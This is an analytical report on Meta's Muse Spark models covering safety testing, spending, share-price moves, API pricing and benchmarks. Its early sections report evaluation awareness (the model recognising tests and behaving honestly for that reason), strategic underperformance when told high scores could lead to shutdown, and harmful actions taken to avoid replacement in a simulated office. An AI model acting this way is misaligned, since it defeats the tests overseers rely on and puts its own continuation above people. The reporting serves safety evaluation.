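Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested) that Apollo Research had observed in any model. In its written reasoning, Muse Spark often called the scenarios "alignment traps" and sometimes named Apollo. It then reasoned that it should behave honestly because this was a test. Meta reported the finding in its launch post and safety report but gave no figure for the rate.

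The finding matters because a safety test is meant to predict how a model behaves in normal use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out that a deceptive model that recognises tests could appear harmless in all of them and act differently afterwards. Apollo did not establish that this had happened with Muse Spark. According to Meta, Apollo believed its results could neither confirm nor rule out that awareness of being tested had influenced the model's deliberate underperformance in some tests.

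Meta followed up by using a language model to search Muse Spark's reasoning for signs of test awareness across ten alignment evaluations. On average, the reasoning contained some suspicion of being tested in 10.9 percent of samples and clear recognition of the test in 3.9 percent.

Suspicion was much more common on public benchmarks (17.6 percent) than on Meta's unpublished ones (1.0 percent). The report's summary gives 19.8 and 2.0 percent, but the lower figures fit its detailed results better. The gap may exist because Muse Spark's training data included information about the public tests, or because the unpublished ones were more realistic.

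Meta then compared the samples in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it did not. The difference was statistically significant on three benchmarks, and on all three the results were better when the model voiced suspicion.

| Benchmark | Measure | Share of samples with suspicion | Result with suspicion | Result without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Correctly declines to answer when information is missing | 8.5% | 82% | 57% |
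| CharXiv, missing images | Invents the content of an image it did not receive | 7.0% | 14% | 32% |
| IHEval | Obeys the right instruction when two conflict | 6.8% | 87% | 82% |

These differences had little effect on the overall scores because suspicion was uncommon. On AbstentionBench, Muse Spark was suspicious in 8.5 percent of the samples, so if awareness caused the whole difference of about 25 points, it raised the average by about two points. By the same calculation, the effect was a little over one point for the missing images and less than half a point for IHEval. On DeceptionBench, where Muse Spark was suspicious more than a third of the time, Meta found no significant effect.

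In its abstract, Meta describes this as an effect in "3 of 20 evaluations", but the detailed comparison covers only ten, so three in ten is the more informative proportion. Meta acknowledged two weaknesses in the comparison. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the samples it identified as possible tests may have been easier for other reasons. For instance, a question with an obviously missing image looks like a test and is easy to handle correctly.

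An experiment can separate these explanations by changing the model's reasoning. Apollo describes doing this with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed the passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. The size of the effect may not carry over to Muse Spark, but the experiment shows that awareness of being tested can change behaviour much more than Meta's comparison would suggest.

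### Why the safety findings did not stop the release

Meta concluded that evaluation awareness was "not a blocking concern for release", arguing mainly that it hardly affected the tests behind the launch decision. On questions about biological and chemical weapons, at most 2.1 percent of Muse Spark's sampled responses mentioned that it might be in a test. Its scores on those questions were also in line with its general ability, whereas hiding dangerous knowledge should have lowered them.

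This argument is reasonable for dangerous knowledge but weaker for the model's character. When Meta told Muse Spark to underperform, its scores on the weapons questions fell by an average of about 32 percentage points. When Meta told it only that a high score could lead to its shutdown, the average drop was under four points and was significant on two of six datasets. Meta called this emerging evidence of strategic behaviour and considered the risk contained.

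The more serious safety result was that Meta placed Muse Spark, without safeguards, in its "high risk" category for chemical and biological threats, because it could not rule out that the model would give substantial help to an attacker. Meta then trained the model to refuse such requests, added filters and user monitoring, and lowered its assessment to "moderate or lower". On one set of hazardous biology questions, the protected system refused 98.0 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for GPT-5.4.

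Meta's assessment also depended on how it released the model. In one simulated office, where the model could avoid replacement only by doing harm, Muse Spark took a harmful action in 47.7 percent of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta argued that this risk did not yet apply because the Meta AI app did not let the model act as that kind of independent agent. It promised further reports if it released the model in substantially different settings. This extra work could have been one reason Meta held back the public API, but Meta did not say so.

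No source gives safety as a reason for the delay from March. The insiders who explained the delay cited performance, and Meta didn't mention it in its launch post, the safety report or *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which introduced the company's revised safety rules on the day of the release. Apollo tested a version from shortly before the launch, so its finding probably came too late to have caused the delay, which reporters already knew about on 12 March.

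Safety work may still have taken up some of the extra weeks, since Meta had to test the model before and after adding the safeguards while also revising its rules. But Meta had already given early versions of Muse Spark to a small share of its users, with the chemical and biological protections switched on. It therefore considered at least some unfinished versions safe enough for limited public use, which makes it less likely that safety concerns delayed the wider release.

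## What the spending figures show

News reports on the delay often mentioned how much Meta was spending on AI. Rajan and colleagues, for example, wrote that the delay came even as the company invested heavily, and cited a plan for $115 billion to $135 billion of capital spending in 2026. Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets, in Meta's case mainly data centres, chips and networks.

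### Planned and actual spending

Meta gives investors a range for the year's capital spending and updates it every quarter. In October 2025 its finance chief, Susan Li, said the dollar growth in capital spending would be "notably larger in 2026 than 2025", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*.

On 28 January 2026, Meta (2026) reported that it had spent $72.22 billion in 2025 and published its first range for 2026 spending. The midpoint, $125 billion, was 73 percent, or about $53 billion, higher than the 2025 total. Spending had grown by 84 percent in 2025, but from a base of $39 billion, so the dollar increase was smaller, at $33 billion.

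| Date of forecast | Range for 2026 | Midpoint | Midpoint compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | $115–135 billion | $125 billion | +73% |
| 29 April | $125–145 billion | $135 billion | +87% |
| 29 July | $130–145 billion | $137.5 billion | +90% |
| 21 October | $135–145 billion | $140 billion | +94% |

Meta raised the top of the range only once, in April, to $145 billion. Hong (2026) calculated in *Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year* that this amount would exceed every country's military budget except those of the United States, China and Russia.

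In its April results, Meta attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices and "to a lesser extent" to data centre costs for future years. Most of the extra $10 billion would therefore buy the same equipment at a higher price. On the investor call, Li gave another reason: "we have continued to underestimate our compute needs" (Fortune, 2026). Neither explanation suggests that Meta was spending more because Avocado was late.

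Meta spent $19.84 billion in the first quarter and, as it reported in July, $31.08 billion in the second. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts third-quarter spending at $34.9 billion, which brings the nine-month total to about $85.8 billion. To end the year within the range it gave in October, Meta would have to spend between $49 billion and $59 billion in the fourth quarter, at least 40 percent more than in the third.

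### What the money buys

A data centre needs land, a building, cooling and a large supply of electricity before anyone can install a processor. New chips in an existing hall can be working within months, but a new campus takes years. Meta announced Hyperion, its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, in December 2024 and expected construction to continue until 2030. It finished pretraining Avocado only a year after the announcement, so whatever it had spent on Hyperion by then could do little for the model.

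Meta makes some commitments even further ahead. 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of Meta's October filing, puts the company's future commitments at about $825 billion. They include $355.7 billion for data centre and energy leases due to start at various dates up to 2036. Another $454.5 billion is for purchases that Meta generally cannot cancel, including those for cloud computing, electricity and parts of its headset and smart-glasses business. Together, these two sums had almost doubled since the end of March. Most of this money will not appear in Meta's capital spending for 2026.

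Capital spending also leaves out some of the costs most closely connected with Avocado. Salaries and rented cloud computing count as operating expenses, and Meta's stake in Scale AI was an investment in another company. Research and development spending, which includes much of the staff cost, rose from $43.9 billion in 2024 to $57.4 billion in 2025, but it covers all of Meta's research, including its work on headsets.

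The headline spending figures are a poor measure of what Meta put into Avocado, because even a very large training run accounts for only a small part of them. Meta has not disclosed how much compute it used for Avocado, but the earlier estimate for Behemoth comes to about 37 million processor-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost about $110 million, less than 0.2 percent of Meta's capital spending in 2025. Experiments, failed runs and post-training can cost many times as much as the final pretraining run, but even a total of twenty times $110 million would be only about 3 percent of that year's capital spending.

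### How the share price moved

The Times published its report on Thursday 12 March, and Meta's shares fell the next day. They fell much further on 30 April, the day after Meta raised its spending forecast.

| Trading day | Meta | Nasdaq composite | S&P 500 | Meta compared with the Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | −3.29% | −0.9% | −0.6% | −2.4 points |
| 30 April | −8.55% | +0.9% | +1.0% | −9.5 points |

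Meta's March figure comes from TradingKey's *Meta Platforms Inc Stock (META) Moved Down by 3.29% on Mar 13* (2026) and its April figure from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*. The index figures come from WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/13/2026* (2026) and its summary for 30 April (2026).

The last column is a simple version of what economists call an abnormal return:

abnormal return = R(Meta) − (α + β × R(market))

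R is the day's percentage change, α is the share's usual drift and β measures how strongly the share normally moves with the market. The table assumes α is 0 and β is 1. If β were 1.3, meaning Meta's shares usually swing more than the index, the results would be −2.1 and −9.7 points, so the assumption makes little difference here.

How unusual such a move is depends on how much Meta's daily return normally differs from the Nasdaq's. If that difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, Meta would trail the Nasdaq by at least 2.4 points on about one trading day in 18 without any special cause. A gap of 9.5 points would practically never happen by chance. The March fall may have been rarer than this calculation suggests, since *META Shares Slip Most In 4 Months After Reported AI Model Delay* (Suresh, 2026) described it during trading as the largest in four months.

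Martin (2026), in *Meta Stock on Sidelines Amid Reported AI Delays*, reported that Meta's shares were down 2 percent on the morning of 13 March while other technology shares were rising, which also suggests that the fall was a response to news about Meta itself. The whole market declined only later that day, as the war in Iran pushed up oil prices. The reported delay was probably the main reason Meta fell more than the market, but TradingKey also mentions regulatory pressure, and Martin noted that Meta was already heading for its third weekly loss in a row.

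The fall in Meta's share price is evidence that investors thought the report was bad for Meta's future profits. Most investors knew no more about Meta's internal tests than other newspaper readers did, so the fall doesn't show that the report was accurate. The same Times article also revealed the talks about licensing Gemini, so the fall can't be attributed to the delay alone.

Meta's shares lost $57.21 each in the April fall. With about 2.53 billion shares, the company lost some $145 billion in market value, more than 14 times the $10 billion increase in planned spending. Investors must have been reacting to something besides this year's extra cost, perhaps an expectation of still higher spending in later years. Briefing.com also cites Meta's second-quarter revenue forecast, which was merely in line with expectations. Investors had not turned against AI companies in general, since Alphabet,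 Google's parent company, rose by almost 10 percent the same day after strong results, helped by AI demand.

Investors did not object to Meta's spending in January. *Meta stock climbs on Q4 earnings beat* reports that the shares jumped by as much as 10 percent after results that included the $115–135 billion plan. That plan was a far bigger increase than the one in April, but Meta announced it alongside profits and revenue that beat analysts' expectations.

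Investors' reactions can also reverse within a day. After the third-quarter results on 21 October, Meta's shares rose more than 5 percent in after-hours trading, and Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) was still reporting the rise the next morning. Meta then lost $124 billion in market value, which Ingham (2026), in *Meta loses $124bn in value*, attributed to the spending plans. Investors were also considering Meta's plan for a new class of shares and a $25 billion privacy penalty from a New Mexico judge, which Meta intended to appeal.

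Other news hurt Meta's shares more in March than the Avocado report did. The shares fell 11 percent in the last full week of the month, and Bloomberg's *Meta's $280 Billion Tailspin Sparks 'Tobacco Moment' Questions* (2026) linked that fall to fears about legal risks and heavy AI spending.

### Whether the delay proved that money does not buy a leading model

Critics could argue from the March report that Meta's obstacle must have been something it could not quickly buy, such as experience, good training data or a well-run organisation. Zuckerberg had told investors in October 2025 that he was "very focused on establishing Meta as the leading frontier AI lab", PYMNTS reported. Meta spent $72 billion on infrastructure that year, hired researchers from its strongest competitors and bought almost half of Scale AI, but its new model still trailed those of three rivals.

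Meta's spending had not produced a leading model by March 2026, and the company had already spent heavily on training Behemoth and got a disappointing result. But one late model at one company can't prove the much broader claim that money does not buy a leading model.

Much of Meta's widely reported 2026 spending came too late to affect Avocado, which finished pretraining in December 2025. Meta spent $19.84 billion in the first three months of 2026, about 14 percent of the midpoint of its latest forecast for the year. Some of the chips it bought in those months could have helped with post-training or with running the model, but the $115–135 billion plan was essentially for Avocado's successors.

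Meta's spending in 2025 is a fairer test, and the critics have a better case there. Part of that money also went into unfinished buildings, but Meta already had tens of thousands of processors when it trained Behemoth. A shortage of compute may still have held the lab back, since Li said Meta kept underestimating its needs. But none of the insiders gave that as a reason for the delay, and the Financial Times reported trouble with new training software, which more processors probably would not have solved.

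Meta's rivals were also spending heavily. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global whom Gerut quotes, expected spending on technology infrastructure to reach $790 billion in 2026, of which Meta's share would be about 18 percent. When several companies spend on this scale, most of them will not have the best model, even if all the spending improves their own models. The useful comparison would be between Avocado and the model Meta would have built with less money, but nobody can observe that model. Muse Spark scored 34 points higher than Llama 4 Maverick on the same version of the Intelligence Index, so the new team had clearly made progress.

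### Whether the spending was justified anyway

Even if Avocado had failed completely, Meta could have used most of the equipment for its advertising business. The systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see run on the same kinds of processors as language models. *Meta将资本支出预期上调50亿美元* (2026), a brief in the Chinese business newspaper 第一财经, reports that Meta said in October it had enough computing power to move it flexibly between its core business, new products and model training.

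The results partly support this argument. Advertising revenue is roughly the number of advertisements shown multiplied by their average price. In the first quarter of 2026, the number rose 19 percent and the price 12 percent, which together increased revenue by about 33 percent (1.19 × 1.12 = 1.33). Management attributed the growth to AI improvements in targeting, measurement and recommendations, but expected the financial return on its investments to build gradually over several years (S&P Global, 2026).

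Meta does not disclose how much of its revenue growth came from AI. Revenue grew 33 percent in the first quarter of 2026, with about four percentage points of that coming from exchange rates. Growth then slowed to 28 percent and 26 percent in the next two quarters, while capital spending rose. Much of the equipment was not yet in use, so the slowdown does not show that the investment was failing, but equipment Meta bought later in the year can't explain the high growth of early 2026.

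Zuckerberg has also defended the spending as a form of insurance. In September 2025 he said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of building too slowly was greater. The argument depends on how likely very capable AI is to arrive soon and what Meta would lose by being unprepared. If that probability is *p*, building early is worthwhile when

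p × cost of being late > (1 − p) × money wasted by building early

With a 20 percent probability and $200 billion at stake, being late would have to cost Meta more than $800 billion to justify building early. Long construction times strengthen Zuckerberg's case, because a company that waits can't catch up in a few months. Meta could also reduce the potential waste by using spare capacity for advertising or renting it to other companies. Zuckerberg told investors in April that a cloud business was definitely under consideration, according to Wallstreetcn. But chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so buying early can be expensive even if demand eventually arrives. The largest unknown is the cost of being late, for which Meta has published no estimate.

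In June 2026, the news site Semafor raised a different objection, that Meta lacks a business that needs frontier models. Better advertising may justify buying processors, but it does not require a frontier model, because a system that ranks advertisements does not have to write software or solve scientific problems. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, and Google does so alongside a large cloud business, so a better model can earn them money directly.

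Semafor's description fitted Meta well at the time. Advertising brought in $59.4 billion of its $60.8 billion revenue in the second quarter. The "other revenue" from its apps was $1.0 billion, up 73 percent in a year but equal to only about 3 percent of that quarter's capital spending. That sum includes fees businesses pay for WhatsApp messaging, so AI sales must have been smaller. Meta had announced new subscriptions for Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook only in late May, along with a trial of paid subscriptions to Meta AI. It had not yet opened its API to developers generally.

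By October, Meta had more to sell, and Zuckerberg told investors in the third-quarter results, "Our investments are paying off" (Meta, 2026). Revenue had grown 26 percent to $64.6 billion. Operating income fell 37 percent to $13.0 billion, mostly because of a $10 billion settlement over young users' safety. Without the settlement, it would have been $22.9 billion, more than 11 percent higher than a year earlier. The company was healthy, but these figures don't separate the return on language models from the return on better advertising.

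The figures also show how expensive the investment had become. Free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital spending, was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Over the first nine months, Meta's operations still produced $97 billion, enough to cover its capital spending. *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元* (2026), from another Chinese financial site, 东方财富网, reports that Meta planned to finance its AI investments partly with debt, partnerships and new equity. Meta could no longer rely on advertising income alone to pay for them.

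The best answer to Semafor is that Meta was trying to build the business it lacked. It wanted to offer AI agents to companies and to its roughly 3.5 billion daily users, and in October it predicted that new AI products would contribute to strong revenue growth in 2027. If people start shopping and searching through an assistant, a weak model could eventually hurt even Meta's advertising. Having its own good model would also keep Meta from depending on a competitor such as Google. But these are reasons to expect a future return. In the spring of 2026, a late model put little income at risk, and advertising revenue still grew 27 percent in the second quarter.

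## What Meta delivered after April

In January, Zuckerberg told investors that after its first models, Meta would "steadily push the frontier" during 2026. By early November, the company had followed the April model with three more versions of Muse Spark, a larger model called Muse Wonder, a cheap one called Muse Ember, and two open-weight models. Most outside developers could not build on any of Meta's new models until July.

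### The wait for the API

Wang wrote on X in April that the Muse Spark API was "coming soon". On 3 June the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had repeatedly delayed the release. The API still had no launch date as of 2 June, according to Reuters' *Meta repeatedly pushes back new AI model release for developers, WSJ says* (2026). A Meta spokesperson told Reuters that some partners were already testing the API and that the company looked forward to releasing it that month.

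Meta opened the API on 9 July, together with Muse Spark 1.1, nine days after the end of June, the month its spokesperson had named. By contrast, Meta had never publicly named a month for Avocado before the March report.

Preparing the API may account for some of the delay. Even when a model works well in Meta's own app, developers need accounts, billing, usage limits and enough reserved computing power that one customer's heavy traffic doesn't slow down everyone else. Meta had little experience with this. The API was its first paid access to its models, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. With Llama, developers had downloaded the weights and run them on their own machines or through a hosting company.

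Meta may also have had less reason to hurry, though no source gives this as a cause of the delay. The April model was weak at coding and long agent tasks, which are much of what developers pay for, and version 1.1 improved on both.

Developers waited three months after Muse Spark's release for the API. The delay reported in March was much shorter, with the release coming a little over three weeks after its reported target. The two delays probably had different causes. Insiders said in March that the model wasn't good enough, but by June it was finished and already in use in Meta's apps. The API delay is therefore little evidence for or against the insiders' ranking of Avocado.

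The March delay mainly kept a better assistant from users of Meta's apps, few of whom knew one was due. The API delay instead affected programmers and businesses, including those who had built products on Llama. From April to July, they could not download Meta's new model, and they could not pay to use it unless Meta had selected them as partners.

Access was still limited in July, when the API opened as a public preview for the United States only, with a waitlist and $20 of free credit. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) noted that Meta had not said when a full release would follow.

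### Prices

Meta charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. A job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 30,000 would cost about 38 cents. At the rates listed in *Meta Sparks A Price War*, the output alone would cost 75 cents with Claude Opus 4.8, 90 cents with GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.50 with Claude Fable 5.

A low price per token doesn't always make a model cheaper to use, because one model may use several times as many tokens as another for the same job. Artificial Analysis therefore also calculates the average cost per task in its index. Muse Spark 1.1 was also cheaper by this measure, at about 26 cents per task compared with 89 cents for GPT-5.4, which had the same score. GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 21 cents.

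Zuckerberg said other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins". But Muse Spark's low price doesn't show that it was cheap to run, because Meta can cover losses on its API with advertising revenue, which OpenAI and Anthropic cannot do on a similar scale.

Meta kept the same prices for versions 1.2 and 1.3, but the cost per task rose to 40 and then 55 cents because the models used more tokens. Version 1.2 took in about 53 percent more input per task than 1.1 and wrote about 36 percent more output, so some of the later improvement came from letting the model work longer. In September, version 1.3 was still the cheapest model with its score. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 scored the same but each cost about 95 cents per task.

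### Muse Spark 1.1 to 1.3

Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index several times during these months, so scores can be compared fairly only within the same version. The table compares each Muse Spark model with the leading model at the time.

| Date of score | Index version | Meta's model | Leading model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | 4.0 | Muse Spark, 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, 57 | 5 |
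| April models, rescored | 4.1 | Muse Spark, 43 | GPT-5.4, 51 | 8 |
| 10 July | 4.1 | Muse Spark 1.1, 51 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | 9 |
| 5 August | 4.1 | Muse Spark 1.2, 54 | Claude Opus 5, 61 | 7 |
| 6 August | 4.1.1 | Muse Spark 1.2, 57 | Claude Opus 5, 63 | 6 |
| 2 September | 4.1.1 | Muse Spark 1.3, 61 | Claude Fable 5.1, 66 | 5 |

Muse Spark 1.1 scored eight points higher than the April model but trailed the leader by slightly more than that model had. In three months, Meta had reached the level of GPT-5.4, which was already available when Muse Spark came out. Other companies were also catching up. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), six laboratories had a model above 50 points by mid-July, up from two in early June.

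Meta's launch figures did not show all of this. Weiss reported that Meta compared version 1.1 with older OpenAI and Anthropic models and did not say how it measured up to their latest ones.

The gap began to close in August. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) traced the gain mainly to GDPval-AA, a test in which a judge compares professional documents. On the revised version of that test, the April model scored 1,144 and version 1.2 scored 1,631. Claude Opus 5 led with 1,852, and a 221-point lead means the judge should prefer its work to version 1.2's about 78 percent of the time.

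Muse Spark 1.2 has two published scores, 54 and 57, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its grading models on 6 August and corrected errors in a test of simulated bank customer service. The old grader for that test had mishandled some runs in which a model recovered from a setback. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2's rose by 2.7, more than any other model's. Version 1.3 scored 61, four points above version 1.2's revised score. Comparing it with the original 54 would overstate the gain as seven points.

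The score on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, also improved. It is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. The April model got about 45 percent of the questions right and 40 percent wrong, while version 1.2 got 38 percent right and about 17 percent wrong. The score rose because version 1.2 guessed far less often. Its factual knowledge had not improved and may have declined slightly. Guessing less is useful in an assistant, though most people would not consider it a sign of greater intelligence.

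Coding, the weakness that both the insiders and Meta had named, improved steadily. The Coding Index score rose from 59 for the April model to 71 for version 1.1. Versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 scored 78, 80 and 85 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) was subtitled "Meta reaches the frontier". Only Anthropic's models scored higher, and version 1.3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public eight weeks earlier. A more powerful setting, then in limited preview for Meta's partners, scored 62 and ranked first on the banking test. The changelog on Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists its first results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra one day later, on 3 September.

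Meta released its image and video models, Muse Image and Muse Video, on 7 July, according to Weiss. Meta had code-named them Mango, and it missed Wang's target of the first half of 2026 by a week.

### Muse Wonder

Meta released its next large model on 12 October, six months after Muse Spark. Its code name had been Watermelon, as 凤凰网 reported, so it was the successor The Decoder had mentioned at the time of the March delay.

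Developers can use one model, Muse Wonder, through the API at $4 per million input tokens. The other, Muse Wonder Full, is available only to subscribers of Muse Code, Meta's coding agent. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) states that the company trained both at Prometheus, a data centre with about a gigawatt of power, and built them on larger base models than Muse Spark's. Both models benefited from infrastructure spending that had come too late for Avocado.

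In the announcement, Meta also addressed "benchmaxxing", the complaint that companies tune their models to popular tests. It compared Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder Full at several levels of reasoning effort, plotting their average scores on the kinds of task it had targeted in post-training against their averages on tasks it had not. For a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. Meta attributed this to the stronger base model.

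The explanation is reasonable. It also implies that Muse Spark's benchmark scores had overstated its general ability, at least compared with Muse Wonder's. But Meta chose both sets of tasks, and the plot compares only Meta's own models.

The first outside result was Meta's best to that point. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Intelligence Index, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The results changed two weeks later, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index.

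| Model | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 50 or less |
| Muse Wonder | – | 44 |

Two of these figures are inferred from what Artificial Analysis wrote. It said that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, went from three points behind the leader to twelve, which puts it at 55 on the older version. It also said that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on version 5, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 50. Artificial Analysis had tested Muse Wonder Full by then, so that model cannot have scored above 50.

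The 44 for Muse Wonder comes from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Meta was therefore at least 8 or exactly 14 points behind the leader on version 5, depending on which of its two models one counts.

None of these models had become worse. Artificial Analysis had dropped GDPval-AA, where Muse Spark had made its largest gains, and SciCode, where version 1.1 had ranked third of all models. It had added difficult tests of scientific research and of changes to real software projects, and moved 60 percent of the index to tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train on, even by accident.

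The fall could mean that Meta had tuned its models to the older public tests, or that the new tests cover tasks its models do less well. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell by a similar amount, so the cause was not unique to Meta. The new tests can't fully explain the result, because Muse Wonder scored about 68 percent on AutomationBench-AA, which was in both versions, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 78. Version 5 is probably the better guide to how the models compare on unfamiliar work, and it puts Meta well behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

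Muse Wonder was also no longer cheap. It cost $6.95 per task on version 5, more than GPT-6 Astra ($6.24), which scored 13 points higher. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27. Meta now competed on price with smaller models such as Muse Ember, which scored 36 for 14 cents a task, a third of what Claude Haiku 5.5 cost for the same score. Muse Ember also beat similarly priced rivals at programming. On a separate index of coding agents, it scored 46 in Muse Code, while Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 37 in Anthropic's own tool.

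Meta met the "steadily" part of Zuckerberg's promise better than the part about "the frontier". From July to November, it released a new language model about once a month, after releasing none between Llama 4 in April 2025 and Muse Spark a year later. Its models led on individual tests, and Muse Wonder Full had the best result of any model on GDP.pdf, one of the nine tests in version 5 of the Intelligence Index. But no Meta model led the index overall at any of these launches, although Meta stayed close to the frontier, and very close in early autumn.

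### From open weights to closed models, and partly back

Muse Spark was the first model Meta had released without open weights, as Artificial Analysis noted in April. Developers who had relied on Llama had good reason to object, because they could no longer run Meta's newest model on their own machines, retrain it on private data or keep using a version after Meta withdrew it. Meta also now set the price.

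Wang told Bloomberg that the change was made for security and performance reasons, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Wang said Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology but wants to keep offering good open alternatives.

The security argument has substance because some of the April model's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, such as filters and user monitoring, only work on Meta's own servers. "Performance" is harder to interpret as a reason for secrecy. A commercial motive seems at least as likely, since a company that gives away its best model will struggle to sell access to it. However, Kitson mentions a podcast in which Zuckerberg suggested that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret.

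Meta resumed releasing open-weight models on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark. Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell it. It is small enough to run on a personal computer, so it could not replace the full Muse Spark.

A much larger release followed on 15 October, three days after Muse Wonder. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion active for each token. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2, which Meta had been selling since August. Meta was now keeping its newest models closed and publishing the weights of an older one about two months after it went on sale.

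Meta's title covers only US models. Among all models whose weights were available in late October, two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, led version 5 of the index with 32 points each. Wang nevertheless told Bloomberg that he expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open. Ten months earlier, Bloomberg's sources had said that Meta was training Avocado with the help of Alibaba's Qwen.

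Muse Spark Open has a more restrictive licence than Glimmer, with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms". That could matter in Europe because, as Kitson points out, the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose a systemic risk. Glimmer's licence better fits the description of open source.

The release also raises the security question again, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model, and Meta can't monitor or recall the copies. Meta gave the model extra safety training and says it met the company's thresholds, but had yet to publish the full evaluation report when it released the model.

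Running the model at home is possible but expensive. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its 816 billion parameters take up about 1.6 terabytes. Meta's demonstration used two Apple Mac Studios with a combined terabyte of memory, so Meta must have stored the parameters in a more compressed form. Most developers will probably use one of the hosting companies instead.

The published parameter count also helps with a question that Meta had left open in April, namely what it did with its tenfold saving in pretraining compute. If the April model had the same 42 billion active parameters as version 1.2, and Meta trained it on as many tokens as Llama 4 Maverick, the standard approximation gives

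6 × 42 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

That is about two and a half times Maverick's compute. With the old method, a model of the same quality would have needed ten times as much, or 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is close to the estimate for Behemoth. On these assumptions, Meta used its new method to build a base model as strong as Behemoth should have been, with roughly a tenth of the compute. Both assumptions could be wrong, because Meta has not published the number of training tokens and may have changed the base model between versions.

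### The Muse agent

In September Meta launched a personal agent called Muse. It works across a user's apps, draws on personal information and continues tasks in the background (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*). Meta had admitted in April that it had a gap in this kind of long, independent work.

Keverenge writes that the staff of Android Authority, a technology site, had found the agent "surprisingly useful in practice", though this is an impression rather than a measured result. When Meta released Muse Wonder in October, it planned to bring the model to the agent soon, starting with subscribers. It also intended to use Muse Wonder to develop specialised models for all Muse users.
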